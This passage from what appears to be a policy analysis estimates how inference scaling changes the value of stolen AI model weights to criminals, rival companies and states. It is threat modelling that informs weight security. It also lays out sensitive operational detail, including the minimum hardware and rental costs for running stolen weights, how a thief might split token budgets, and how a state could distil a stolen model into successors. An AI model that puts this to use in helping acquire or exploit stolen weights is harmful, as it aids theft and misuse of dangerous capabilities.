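An exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude would mean 25 times the tokens, not 14. Perhaps the 1.4 came from writing 14 as 1.4 × 10. Both figures are within the range from 2023, so the slip doesn't change his conclusion, but it nearly doubles the number of tokens needed to make up for a smaller training run.

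The increase in compute is probably smaller still, because Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens and a smaller model needs less computation for each one. Under a common rule of thumb, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then be about a third of the size, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times the computation. He acknowledges this limitation of counting tokens, which also means his figure isn't quite comparable with the 2023 one, which is in compute.

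The two groups also contain different models, made at different times and by different methods. A reasoning model in the smaller group may use many tokens because its developer trained it to, and its score reflects that training as well as the tokens. The exchange rate describes what models have achieved on this benchmark, and a particular open model may not reach 70% even with 14 times the tokens.

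Better methods can matter as much as training or inference compute. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) has a capability index score of 148 and an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. GPT-5 (August 2025) has a score of 150 and roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, K2.5 would have needed about 17 times GPT-5's tokens to make up for an elevenfold difference in training compute. It may have used more tokens, but nearly six months of progress in training methods, perhaps including distillation, probably explains much of why the scores are so close. A thief's lead therefore shrinks over time even if nobody uses more inference compute.

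### Does more spending shrink the lead or widen it?

If both success rates rise with the logarithm of spending, the added value does too. Let the stolen model start G points ahead at some baseline budget, and let it gain s points per tenfold increase in spending while the alternative gains a. At x times the baseline,

added value = G + (s − a) × log₁₀(x)

The table uses invented figures for two kinds of task. On the first, the stolen model gains 5 points per tenfold increase and the alternative gains 10. On the second, the stolen model gains 15 and the alternative gains 5.

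| Spending per task | First task: stolen model | First task: alternative | First task: added value | Second task: stolen model | Second task: alternative | Second task: added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| $100 | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| $1,000 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| $10,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

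A thief who can spend $10 per task would value the two thefts equally. For a thief who can spend $10,000 per task, the first theft is worthless and the second is worth three times as much as at $10.

The cleanest evidence on how much real models gain from more inference compute comes from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train. MIRI compared each model's scores at low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per tenfold increase in tokens as the smaller one. On τ²-bench, which tests conversation combined with tool use, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more on harder benchmarks and the smaller one gained more on easier ones, where the larger presumably had less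 room to improve.

Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. His gpt-oss results suggest the opposite, since the smaller model gained least from extra tokens on those tasks. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because each slope comes from two points and a ratio of slopes can be very large just because the smaller model hardly improved. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, which might favour the smaller model.

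Cyber tests also point to a widening lead on long tasks. On The Last Ones, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went further. The open model was an adequate and cheaper substitute until it stalled, after which more tokens helped very little. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to stay on course. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

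On shorter cyber tasks, open models trail closed ones by about the same number of months whatever the token budget. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, each open model still matched the same closed models. But newer models gain more from large budgets, so the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability at those budgets. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If the doubling time falls to about three months at 50 million tokens, as AISI's trends suggest, that model can handle tasks about 2.5 times as long.

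The best case for convergence comes from a study by Lyptus Research. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on cyber tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens. Open models were about 5.7 months behind, which was also the doubling time at the frontier, so they trailed by about one doubling. At GPT-5.3 Codex's rate, a doubling takes about 2.5 times as many tokens. An open model that gained as much from extra tokens and cost 40% as much per token would therefore match the frontier at equal spending. GLM-5.2 costs a little over half as much as Opus 4.6, which is not far from that price. But if open models tend to stall as GLM-5.2 did, they won't gain as much from the extra tokens.

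The evidence suggests that open models converge with closed ones on short tasks, routine software and questions that open models already answer well, so a thief with a large budget gains little over someone who downloads an open model for free. For hard exploits, long network attacks and difficult scientific programming, it suggests that closed models widen their lead, though mostly in tests that gave each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. A cheap open model could do better in a comparison at equal cost, particularly if its user can make many attempts and check the results.

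## A few hard tasks, work at scale, and training data

The effect of extra inference compute on the value of a theft also depends on what the thief wants the model for. Some thieves want answers to a few hard questions. Others want a large volume of ordinary work, for instance to sell access to the model or to use it across a government. A state or a rival company may want the stolen model mainly to help build a better one, by having it generate training data or do AI research.

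### Work at scale

The best-known argument that inference scaling makes weights less worth stealing comes from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published that February. It has four premises:

1. Developers largely stop increasing training compute, so frontier models stay at roughly the level of GPT-4.
2. The inference compute behind each answer grows by a factor of 100.
3. Stealing the weights saves the thief the cost of training a model at that level, and this cost falls about fourfold a year as chips and training methods improve.
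4. The thief still has to pay for inference. For anyone working on the scale of today's leading AI products, inference makes up most of the total bill and costs far more than training the stolen model did.

Ord's appendix gives the arithmetic. Suppose a developer trains a model with N weights on D tokens, and people then use it for d tasks of I tokens each. Leaving out constant factors, the total compute is

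C ≈ ND + post-training + dNI

A thief avoids the first two terms but still incurs the third. If post-training is small, the thief avoids D/(D + dI) of the total. Ord's rough figure for D in a GPT-4-level model is 10 trillion tokens, which gives the following shares.

| What the thief does | Tokens generated | Share of total compute avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens | 100 million | 99.999% |
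| 100 tasks, with 1,000 runs of 10 million tokens each | 1 trillion | 91% |
| 10 billion questions at 1,000 tokens each | 10 trillion | 50% |
| 10 billion questions at 100,000 tokens each | 1,000 trillion | 1% |

The last two rows show Ord's case. When each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the share of total compute that the thief saves drops from half to a hundredth. In the first two rows, the thief saves nearly all of it, even with very long runs.

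The second premise has held up well. In later posts, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises, Ord argues that most recent gains in reasoning came from spending more compute each time someone uses a model. The first premise looks weaker. When Ord revised the argument in October 2025, he moved the plateau from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and newer models have since solved tasks that older ones could not at any budget tested. MIRI's data also show that models with more training compute score higher at every level of token use. A thief who takes the newest weights therefore still gains capabilities that more inference compute alone can't provide.

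The third premise values the weights at the cost of replacing them, which is right only for a thief who could have trained the model. If that cost falls fourfold each year, a model like GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, could be replaced for about $5 million after two years. But a criminal group has no chips, data or research staff for a training run, so to the group the weights are worth whatever it can do with them.

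There is also a gap between the fourth premise and the conclusion. In the earlier example, the thief saves the same $500 million in training costs whether running the model costs $50 million or $5 billion a year. At the higher running cost, fewer thieves can afford to use the model. The argument therefore works better as a claim about who can exploit a theft than as a claim about what the weights are worth to someone who can.

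Ord makes a more cautious claim in the October version, that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. That seems right for work at scale. Someone who wants a million routine tasks done can usually buy or download a model that does them, and stealing one would save only part of the cost.

### Terrorists, states and the price of a run

A month before Ord's first version, Ryan Kidd of the AI safety training programme MATS made a related argument in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. OpenAI had just announced o3, which cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Kidd thought terrorists who stole such a model would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from it. If a state stole it, the advantage would go to whichever country had the most chips and electricity for inference.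 So he expected fewer actors could make full use of a stolen model, and he worried less that one reckless group would act alone.

Kidd also saw that inference could make theft easier. If it can replace some of a model's size, the best models will be smaller than they would otherwise be. Some proposals for stopping theft limit how fast data can leave a data centre, and under such a limit a file a quarter of the size takes a quarter of the time to copy out. MIRI finds that developers are choosing smaller models for a given amount of training compute, by a factor of about 0.58 a year. But training compute has also grown, so the files may not have shrunk.

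The price of $3,000 per task was high even for o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, o3 scored 75.7% at a setting that kept the whole test under $10,000, and 87.5% at the expensive one. $3,000 is also a lot to spend on a visual puzzle but not on an answer a group badly wants, and ten such tasks would cost $30,000. Kidd wrote of eliciting "much" output, and his point holds for a group that needs a great deal of it, but the cost of inference offers little protection against a group with ten questions.

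Prices have also fallen quickly. Kidd himself estimated that inference costs fall about tenfold a year, and MIRI estimates a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks. At MIRI's rate, a $3,000 task costs about $41 a year later. The rate is very uncertain, since other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, but it is clearer that costs are falling. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, which puts o3's cost at $4,500 per task, describes a stark improvement in efficiency with GPT-5.2 a year later.

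These price falls only partly help a thief, because much of the improvement comes from new models that reach the old score with less computation. A stolen copy of o3 becomes cheaper to run as chip prices fall and serving software improves, but o3 itself doesn't become more efficient. A group that couldn't afford o3 in January 2025 could probably afford the same ability a year or two later, most likely by downloading a newer open model. So falling prices undermine Kidd's reassurance about terrorists, but they don't give terrorists more reason to steal an old model.

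Ord has since argued that the cost of the best performance is rising. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to work out what each agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. On each curve he marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, beyond which further spending brings very little improvement. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 at its saturation point. o3 cost $40 and $350 at the same points. A human engineer costs $120 an hour.

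The higher figures are probably too high. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates, and Ord divides the most an agent is allowed to spend on any task by the length of a task it completes half the time. That limit has to be large enough for the longest tasks the agent ever completes, so a typical task costs much less. In the earlier analysis of individual successful runs in METR's data, the cost was near 3% of a human's and showed no upward trend.

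A thief who wants work at scale will run the model near its sweet spot, where the same money buys more work. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) supports this, finding that techniques such as voting and self-revision rarely improve results enough to justify their cost, and that better models do more to lower the cost of a correct answer. A thief with one important question can instead keep spending until the model reaches its plateau. Even at Ord's figure of $350 an hour, o3 would cost only about $525 on a task at its limit of an hour and a half.

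### A few hard tasks

Ord's October report adds the case that the February one left out. A thief may want high performance on a small number of tasks, such as finding information needed for chemical or biological weapons, rather than to run the model at scale. Ord observes that if performance rises with inference compute, "a larger number of models" can reach the level this thief needs.

A thief can ignore the extra cost of using a weaker model only if the number of tasks is small. Under his February rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then need about 27 times the inference to match the better model (10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27). If the better model costs $10 per task, the weaker one would cost $270, which adds $2,600 for ten tasks and $260 million for a million tasks.

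A small model can sometimes do well with a lot of inference compute. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an open model with 27 billion weights on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and writing fast code for AI chips. They divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. At equal cost, this approach beat a frontier model on half the tasks. Every task had a verifier that could score each attempt, which is close to ideal for the smaller model.

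In Ord's added case, weaker models become more dangerous in the wrong hands, so a developer has more reason to protect its older and smaller ones. But many of the additional models that reach the required level will be free to download, and if the thief can use one of those, he doesn't need to steal anything. The best weights become more valuable to the thief only on tasks where weaker models plateau below the required level.

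His example is also a hard case for the argument, because extra inference helps most where a model can check its own work. A weapons programme would get much of its feedback from a laboratory, and AISI says the gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

#### Short runs or long ones

Someone with a few hard tasks also has to decide whether to divide the tokens into many short runs or fewer long ones. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. As calculated earlier, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens with short runs and about 167 million with long ones, so short runs appear to be about four times as efficient.

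That comparison assumes that one success is as good as another. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends cost per success when an actor can move between many targets, retry without consequence and make do with an occasional success. A thief who needs one particular task done is in a different position. This thief can buy 25 short runs for the price of one long run, but whether any of them succeeds depends on why short runs fail.

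| Situation | Short runs of 2 million tokens | One run of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance, and failures are free | 72% (25 runs) | 30% |
| The model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never the rest | 5% (25 runs) | 30% |
| The task allows only one attempt | 5% (1 run) | 30% |

The 72% is 1 − 0.95^25. In the second row, the percentages are the chances of success on a task picked at random, and repeating short runs adds nothing because the remaining tasks need more than 2 million tokens. Real sets of tasks fall somewhere between the first two rows. AISI's simulated network attack is an example of the second row, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, regardless of the number of attempts.

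The assumption that failures cost nothing is also stronger than it sounds. Suppose each failed attempt adds the equivalent of f million tokens. Short runs then take the equivalent of 40 + 19f million tokens per success, because there are 19 failures for every success, and long runs take about 167 + 2.3f million. The two are equal when f is 7.6, which is about $1.50 if a 50-million-token run costs $10. Long runs are therefore cheaper if each failure costs the thief more than $1.50, in a person's time to check the result or in the risk of discovery. Short runs keep their advantage on a computer-checked proof, but they lose it almost immediately on anything that a person has to inspect or a victim might notice.

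The best division is sometimes in between. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 problems where every submission is scored, so that they could follow progress during a run. They compared each agent with the simple alternative of making independent attempts and keeping the best. If one person makes n such attempts and another makes m, the first person has the best attempt with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, every tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points.

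Early in a session, several agents improved faster by continuing than they would have by starting again. At the largest budgets, with results pooled across problems, all four improved more slowly by continuing. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues used this crossover point to split 100 million tokens into three sessions. The three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones, so they would win about 82% of comparisons with the long session and 89% with the short ones. This single result suggests that a thief could waste much of a large budget by dividing it badly. Finding the right division takes trial runs, which would use a small share of the budget for someone planning thousands of runs but a large share for someone planning five.

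### Training data for a successor

So far the thief has used inference compute to get answers. A developer can also use it during training, and this changes Ord's conclusion about theft. The method he discusses is iterated distillation and amplification, which works as follows:

1. Amplify the model by giving it far more inference compute than usual, with long chains of thought, many attempts or a search, and keep the best answers.
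2. Distil those answers by training the model, or a new one, to produce them directly with much less compute.
3. Amplify the improved model in the same way, and repeat.

Each round starts from a better model, so the same amount of search should find better answers than it did in the round before.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the clearest success. It began in 2017 as a network with no information about Go except the rules. In each round, copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, and before every move a search ran the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the games' winners. According to Ord, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, it stopped improving at an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, compared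 with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

The final network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, which is professional strength. Someone who stole it could have played at that level with very little compute, without running the 29 million games used to train it. When developers use inference compute for training, the weights store the result, so a thief gets it without repeating the computation. Ord doesn't apply this part of his analysis to theft, but it reverses his first argument, which assumed that the growth in compute would come after training.

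#### How far the loop can go

Recent work on language models suggests why the loop helps and why it might stop. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a model that revises its own answers and then trains on the results. In the idealised case, the model's first answer after n rounds of training is as good as the original model's answer after n revisions.

Suppose a model starts at 40% accuracy, and each revision corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. One revision brings it to 50%, a second to 57.5% and a third to about 63%. Three rounds of training on the revised answers would give it 63% on the first attempt. But neither repeated revision nor training on the revisions can take this model past 80%, where it spoils as many answers as it corrects. To go higher, it would have to become better at revising or get information from somewhere else. AlphaGo Zero got such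 information from the rules of Go, which determine who has won.

There is good evidence for a single turn of the loop. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models wrote several solutions to mathematics problems, checked them repeatedly, and were then trained on the solutions that passed. In most settings, the trained models did better on new problems with one attempt than the original models did with the same checking at the time of use, which takes many more calls per problem. Someone with many problems to solve would therefore use much less compute by doing the checking once, for training, than by repeating it for every problem.

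The evidence that developers repeat the loop many times is weaker. Reports suggest that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the output of o1, and in a reply to Kidd's post the writer Gwern Branwen argued that producing such training data is much of what a model like o1 is for. Any session in which o1 finds the right answer can become a training example once someone removes the dead ends. But Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the full method successfully on language models, which he thought was a reason for doubt. In August 2026 MIRI still found only circumstantial evidence. The conditions for the loop exist, since developers favour small models that are cheap to run and the price of high-quality reasoning is falling fast. But outsiders can't see whether anyone is running it.

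Developers already use a weak form of the loop, since ordinary reinforcement learning trains models on their own successful chains of thought. It is unclear how far it can improve models in subjects without automatic checks. The loop may also take a lot of compute. According to the summary of Ord's later posts, he found that reinforcement learning scales much worse than either inference or the main stage of training.

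#### Why a state might want this most

A thief who wants training data can use cost per success without adjustment, because failed attempts do no harm and the order in which problems are solved doesn't matter. Suppose a state wants a million checked solutions to problems like those in AISI's illustration. At 40 million tokens per solution and $10 per 50 million tokens, short runs would produce them for $8 million. Long runs would cost about $33 million, but would solve some problems that short runs never solve. Solutions to those problems are more valuable as training data because a model learns little from problems it can already do. Both sums are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model.

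A state that uses a stolen model to train a successor keeps a data set and a new model, while other thieves keep only the stolen model's answers. A stolen model goes out of date in months as open models catch up, but the state can use the data to train several later models of its own design. A state can also keep the work secret and is more likely than a criminal group to have researchers and chips for training.

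A state could also distil the model through paid access, but with the weights it would get full chains of thought and as many unfiltered answers as its hardware allows. It could even continue training the stolen model itself, which a customer can't do.

The main objection is that the developer has the same weights, probably more chips, and staff who know the model. If the loop works, the developer can run it too, and faster. A theft might then let a state catch up with the developer for a while without giving it a way to keep up. The theft would still be very valuable to a state that would otherwise be a year behind.

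### Research labour

A stolen model could also speed up a state's AI research by writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results. Inference scaling has mixed effects on this use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if good performance takes a hundred times the inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or run them all a hundred times more slowly. A state with enough hardware for 10,000 copies would then get the work of 100.

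But a few very able researchers may be worth more than many mediocre ones, and a thief can use long runs for hard decisions and short runs for routine coding. Experiments, which took most of the money in METR's NanoGPT tests, are likely to be the tighter limit. A thief that already runs a large research programme can use the stolen model on its own chips, but one without such a programme would lack the means to run the experiments.

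### Which thieves gain and which lose

Inference scaling hurts thieves who want volume but have little compute. A criminal group selling access to a stolen model must pay for the compute behind every long answer, while competing with free open models and with developers who have better hardware. Ord and Kidd are both right about this group. A state that wants the same kind of work can afford the compute, but it could use an open model for most of that work, so inference scaling hurts it less and it still gains little from the theft.

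A thief with a few hard tasks gains from stolen weights, even with fairly little money, if the model keeps improving with longer runs and the thief can recognise a good answer. The gain is largest for tasks that the developer refuses to do for customers and that open models can't complete at any budget. It disappears if an open model can do the job with 27 times the tokens, because someone with only ten questions can easily afford them. Kidd's argument is falsely reassuring here because it is based on the cost of producing a large amount of output, and this thief needs only a little.

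A state or large rival company that wants to train a successor has the most to gain from stolen weights, but its gain is also the hardest to estimate. If distillation gives only a round or two of improvement, the weights save the thief some months and the cost of buying answers. If distillation keeps working for many rounds, the weights are a starting point for models the thief could not otherwise have built, and each additional chip the thief owns makes the weights more valuable.

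## How much inference compute different thieves could bring

A thief may run short of usable hardware before running out of money. A group with $10,000 could pay for a hundred runs at $100 each but have no machine large enough to hold the model. A state laboratory may own thousands of suitable chips but have none free this month. A thief's budget therefore depends on the price of an attempt, the smallest set of hardware that can run the model, and the number of tokens that hardware can process in the time available.

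### The price of an attempt

Token prices vary too much for one figure to represent them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of list prices since 2020, finds that a million input tokens have cost between $0.01 and $150. The median price fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that $300 at list prices buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the open-weight Kimi K2.6, both strong models. That is $60 and $12 per million output tokens, apparently including the accompanying input. Agent runs look far cheaper per token because most of their tokens are repeated input. AISI's runs cost about 20 cents per million tokens, and Opus 4.6 cost 85 cents.

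Few thieves would find a single attempt too expensive at these prices. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 repeatedly completed a difficult cyber task in a controlled test for about $1,000 each time. Money becomes a limit when a thief wants many attempts at many tasks. At $85 per run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $85,000, and 100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks cost $85 million.

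### The smallest machine that can run the model

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion weights and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion, so at the same precision they would need 800 and 1,400 gigabytes. Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, and a stolen frontier model could be larger than any of these.

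The Nvidia rack in Epoch AI's analysis has 72 chips and 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, or about 186 gigabytes per chip. K2.6's weights would need three such chips and K3's would need eight. Each run also needs memory for its own text, but only about 4 gigabytes for K2.6 at 130,000 tokens, by Epoch AI's figures.

The minimum hardware is therefore roughly one server with eight recent chips, or a few linked servers for a larger closed model. If a thief rented the chips at $5 an hour each, a price made up for illustration, eight would cost $960 a day. For a small group, finding a supplier and getting an unfamiliar model to run could be harder than paying for the chips.

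### Why a thief's tokens may cost more than the developer's

The chip time needed per token depends on how many runs share the chips. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds for K2.6 on a full rack. Each reading produces one token for each run sharing the rack, so 870 runs get 870 tokens from a single reading.

In Epoch AI's simplified model, each run has 8,000 tokens of input and writes 1,000 tokens of output. A rack that serves B runs at once needs

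max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

to finish them. The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data, and the slower of the two sets the pace. A single run gets about 1,150 tokens a second out of the rack, while 870 runs get 667,000 between them. A token therefore costs the lone user nearly 600 times as much.

A developer with millions of customers can keep its racks full, but a thief has only their own work to run. A hundred of these runs at once would bring the rack to 16% of its maximum output, so each token would cost about six times as much as on a full rack. The penalty is smaller for work with long inputs, because fewer runs are needed to keep the chips busy. With 25,000 tokens of input, about 130 are enough, which a thief could reach by making ten attempts at each of thirteen tasks at the same time. That thief would lose little, while one who does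 only a single long run would pay the most per token.

Developers also have serving software that stores the results of processing an agent's history, so the model doesn't have to process it again at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark of long coding sessions in which more than 95% of that processing is reusable. In those sessions, a thief whose software reused none of it would have to process at least twenty times as much input as a developer whose software reused all of it.

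Hardware can make a similar difference. NVIDIA says its GB300 racks can cost as little as one-tenth as much per token as an eight-chip server with its older H200 chips. That is a vendor's best case, but a thief is more likely than a leading developer to be using old chips.

On the other hand, a thief saves the profit margin and training costs included in the developer's price. Let μ be their share of the list price, and let u be the thief's output as a share of what the developer gets from the same hardware. If both pay the same for hardware,

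thief's cost / list price = (1 − μ) / u

If μ is 50%, a thief who matches the developer's output pays half the list price, one who gets half the output pays the full list price, and one who gets 16% pays about three times the list price. If the developer sells at a loss, μ is negative and the thief is unlikely to save anything.

### What small groups and criminals could rent

Epoch AI estimates that the 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 500 million output tokens a second from K2.6. The estimate assumes requests with 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which resemble the steps of a long agent run. A run of 100 million tokens is about 775 such requests. At Epoch's rate, eight chips could complete about 130 runs a day, and each run would cost $7 at the invented rent.

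A thief would probably do worse than that. With a tenth of the output, the same server would complete 13 runs a day at about $73 each, close to the $85 list price for a run on Opus 4.6. A small group with $10,000 could afford a little over a hundred long runs, enough for serious work on about ten tasks. The main constraint on such a group is the minimum hardware, followed by the total bill.

A thief with more money can make more runs at once but can't make one run finish much sooner. Each 100-million-token run includes about 775,000 output tokens. Generating them would take about six hours at 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept.

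A criminal organisation with $1 million could rent about 35 of these servers, or 280 chips, for a month. That is a tiny part of the market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips against Nvidia's H100, have been sold worldwide since 2022. US-headquartered cloud providers have about 16 million of them. The rental wouldn't stand out by its size, although a provider might notice something else about the customer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

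A criminal organisation is limited mainly by how much it can spend in total, because it has to earn back the cost of renting compute. Some criminals avoid this cost by hijacking other people's computing accounts, leaving the victims to pay, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

Hardware rents could also rise. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. It expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier capabilities, especially for long agent runs. Anyone who rents hardware would pay more, but a thief who already owns chips would be partly protected.

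### Companies with their own chips

A rival AI company already has the hardware, the serving software and people who know how to run large models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A company with a hundredth of that, about 17,000, could afford to set aside several thousand for a stolen model.

The company would have to take those chips from customers, experiments or training. It may do so gladly if the stolen model is better than its own. But it can't openly offer the stolen model to customers, who would otherwise help keep the chips busy and pay for them. A company is therefore limited by how much capacity it will spare over time, which may be much less than it owns.

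### China and other states

China has the second most AI chips of any country, far behind the US. Bogaart and colleagues put the US share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western capacity. A colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their known work and got 2.8 million. ChinaTalk admits that the second method involves much more guesswork, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

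By these figures, China as a whole has only about 1.6 times OpenAI's capacity. The largest uncertainty is how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's national total. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

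A single site gives a better idea of what a state could assign to one project. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the campus's cooling units in satellite images, estimated its power from them, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contains. Their estimate of 81,000 is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

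Horinger is small by American standards, but it could support a great deal of inference. If its chips were as productive per H100-equivalent as the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's model, it could complete about 530,000 runs a day with a model like K2.6, at 100 million tokens per run. At a tenth of that output, which would allow for a larger model and less efficient software, it could complete 53,000 a day. At that lower rate, ten attempts at each of a hundred hard tasks would take less than half an hour of the site's capacity.

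H100-equivalents aren't an ideal unit for this calculation because they measure arithmetic speed, while inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Nvidia's B200 does arithmetic about 3.3 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, but it has only a little under twice the memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Huawei chip may therefore be better at running models than its H100-equivalent rating implies.

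Chip supply will limit China more than electricity or buildings. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) find over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the US, a much smaller gap than the one in AI chips. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows to nine-fold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

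The world's capacity to run agents is growing faster than chip counts suggest. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit compute, the measure used to calculate H100-equivalents. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A state that can't buy the newest chips would probably gain less.

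States other than the US and China share the remaining 18% or so with everyone else. A state with 0.1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents would have 20,000, a quarter of Horinger's total. It could run thousands of hard tasks for its own use. A thief with little compute might also sell the weights to a state. Banerjee guesses that some states would pay $100 million or more, although he doubts the weights are worth that much if open models are only months behind.

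#### What the chips could do instead

For a state that owns its chips, the rent matters less than the work the chips would otherwise do. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training (about 40% of an H100's peak at the precision commonly used), Horinger would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. That is roughly 14 times the estimated compute of Kimi K2.5's training run. A state that ran stolen weights there for a month would give up a substantial amount of training.

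Smaller projects need much less compute. The million checked solutions in the earlier training-data example need 40 trillion tokens, which Horinger could process in about a week at a tenth of the modelled output. The same week of compute could instead go to three or four training runs the size of K2.5's. A state might accept that trade-off if it expects the solutions to improve its next model, but a state whose own models are nearly as good as the stolen one probably wouldn't.

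A state could also use the stolen weights heavily without delaying its own models by much if the stolen model handles inference that the state's own model would otherwise do, or runs on old chips that are no longer much use for training.

### How far a fixed budget goes over time

The cost of reaching a given score on a test falls quickly, but estimates of the rate differ. In March 2025, Adamczewski found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the cost fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and the score, with a median of 50.

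Epoch AI's more recent estimate is lower. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. Costs fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability.

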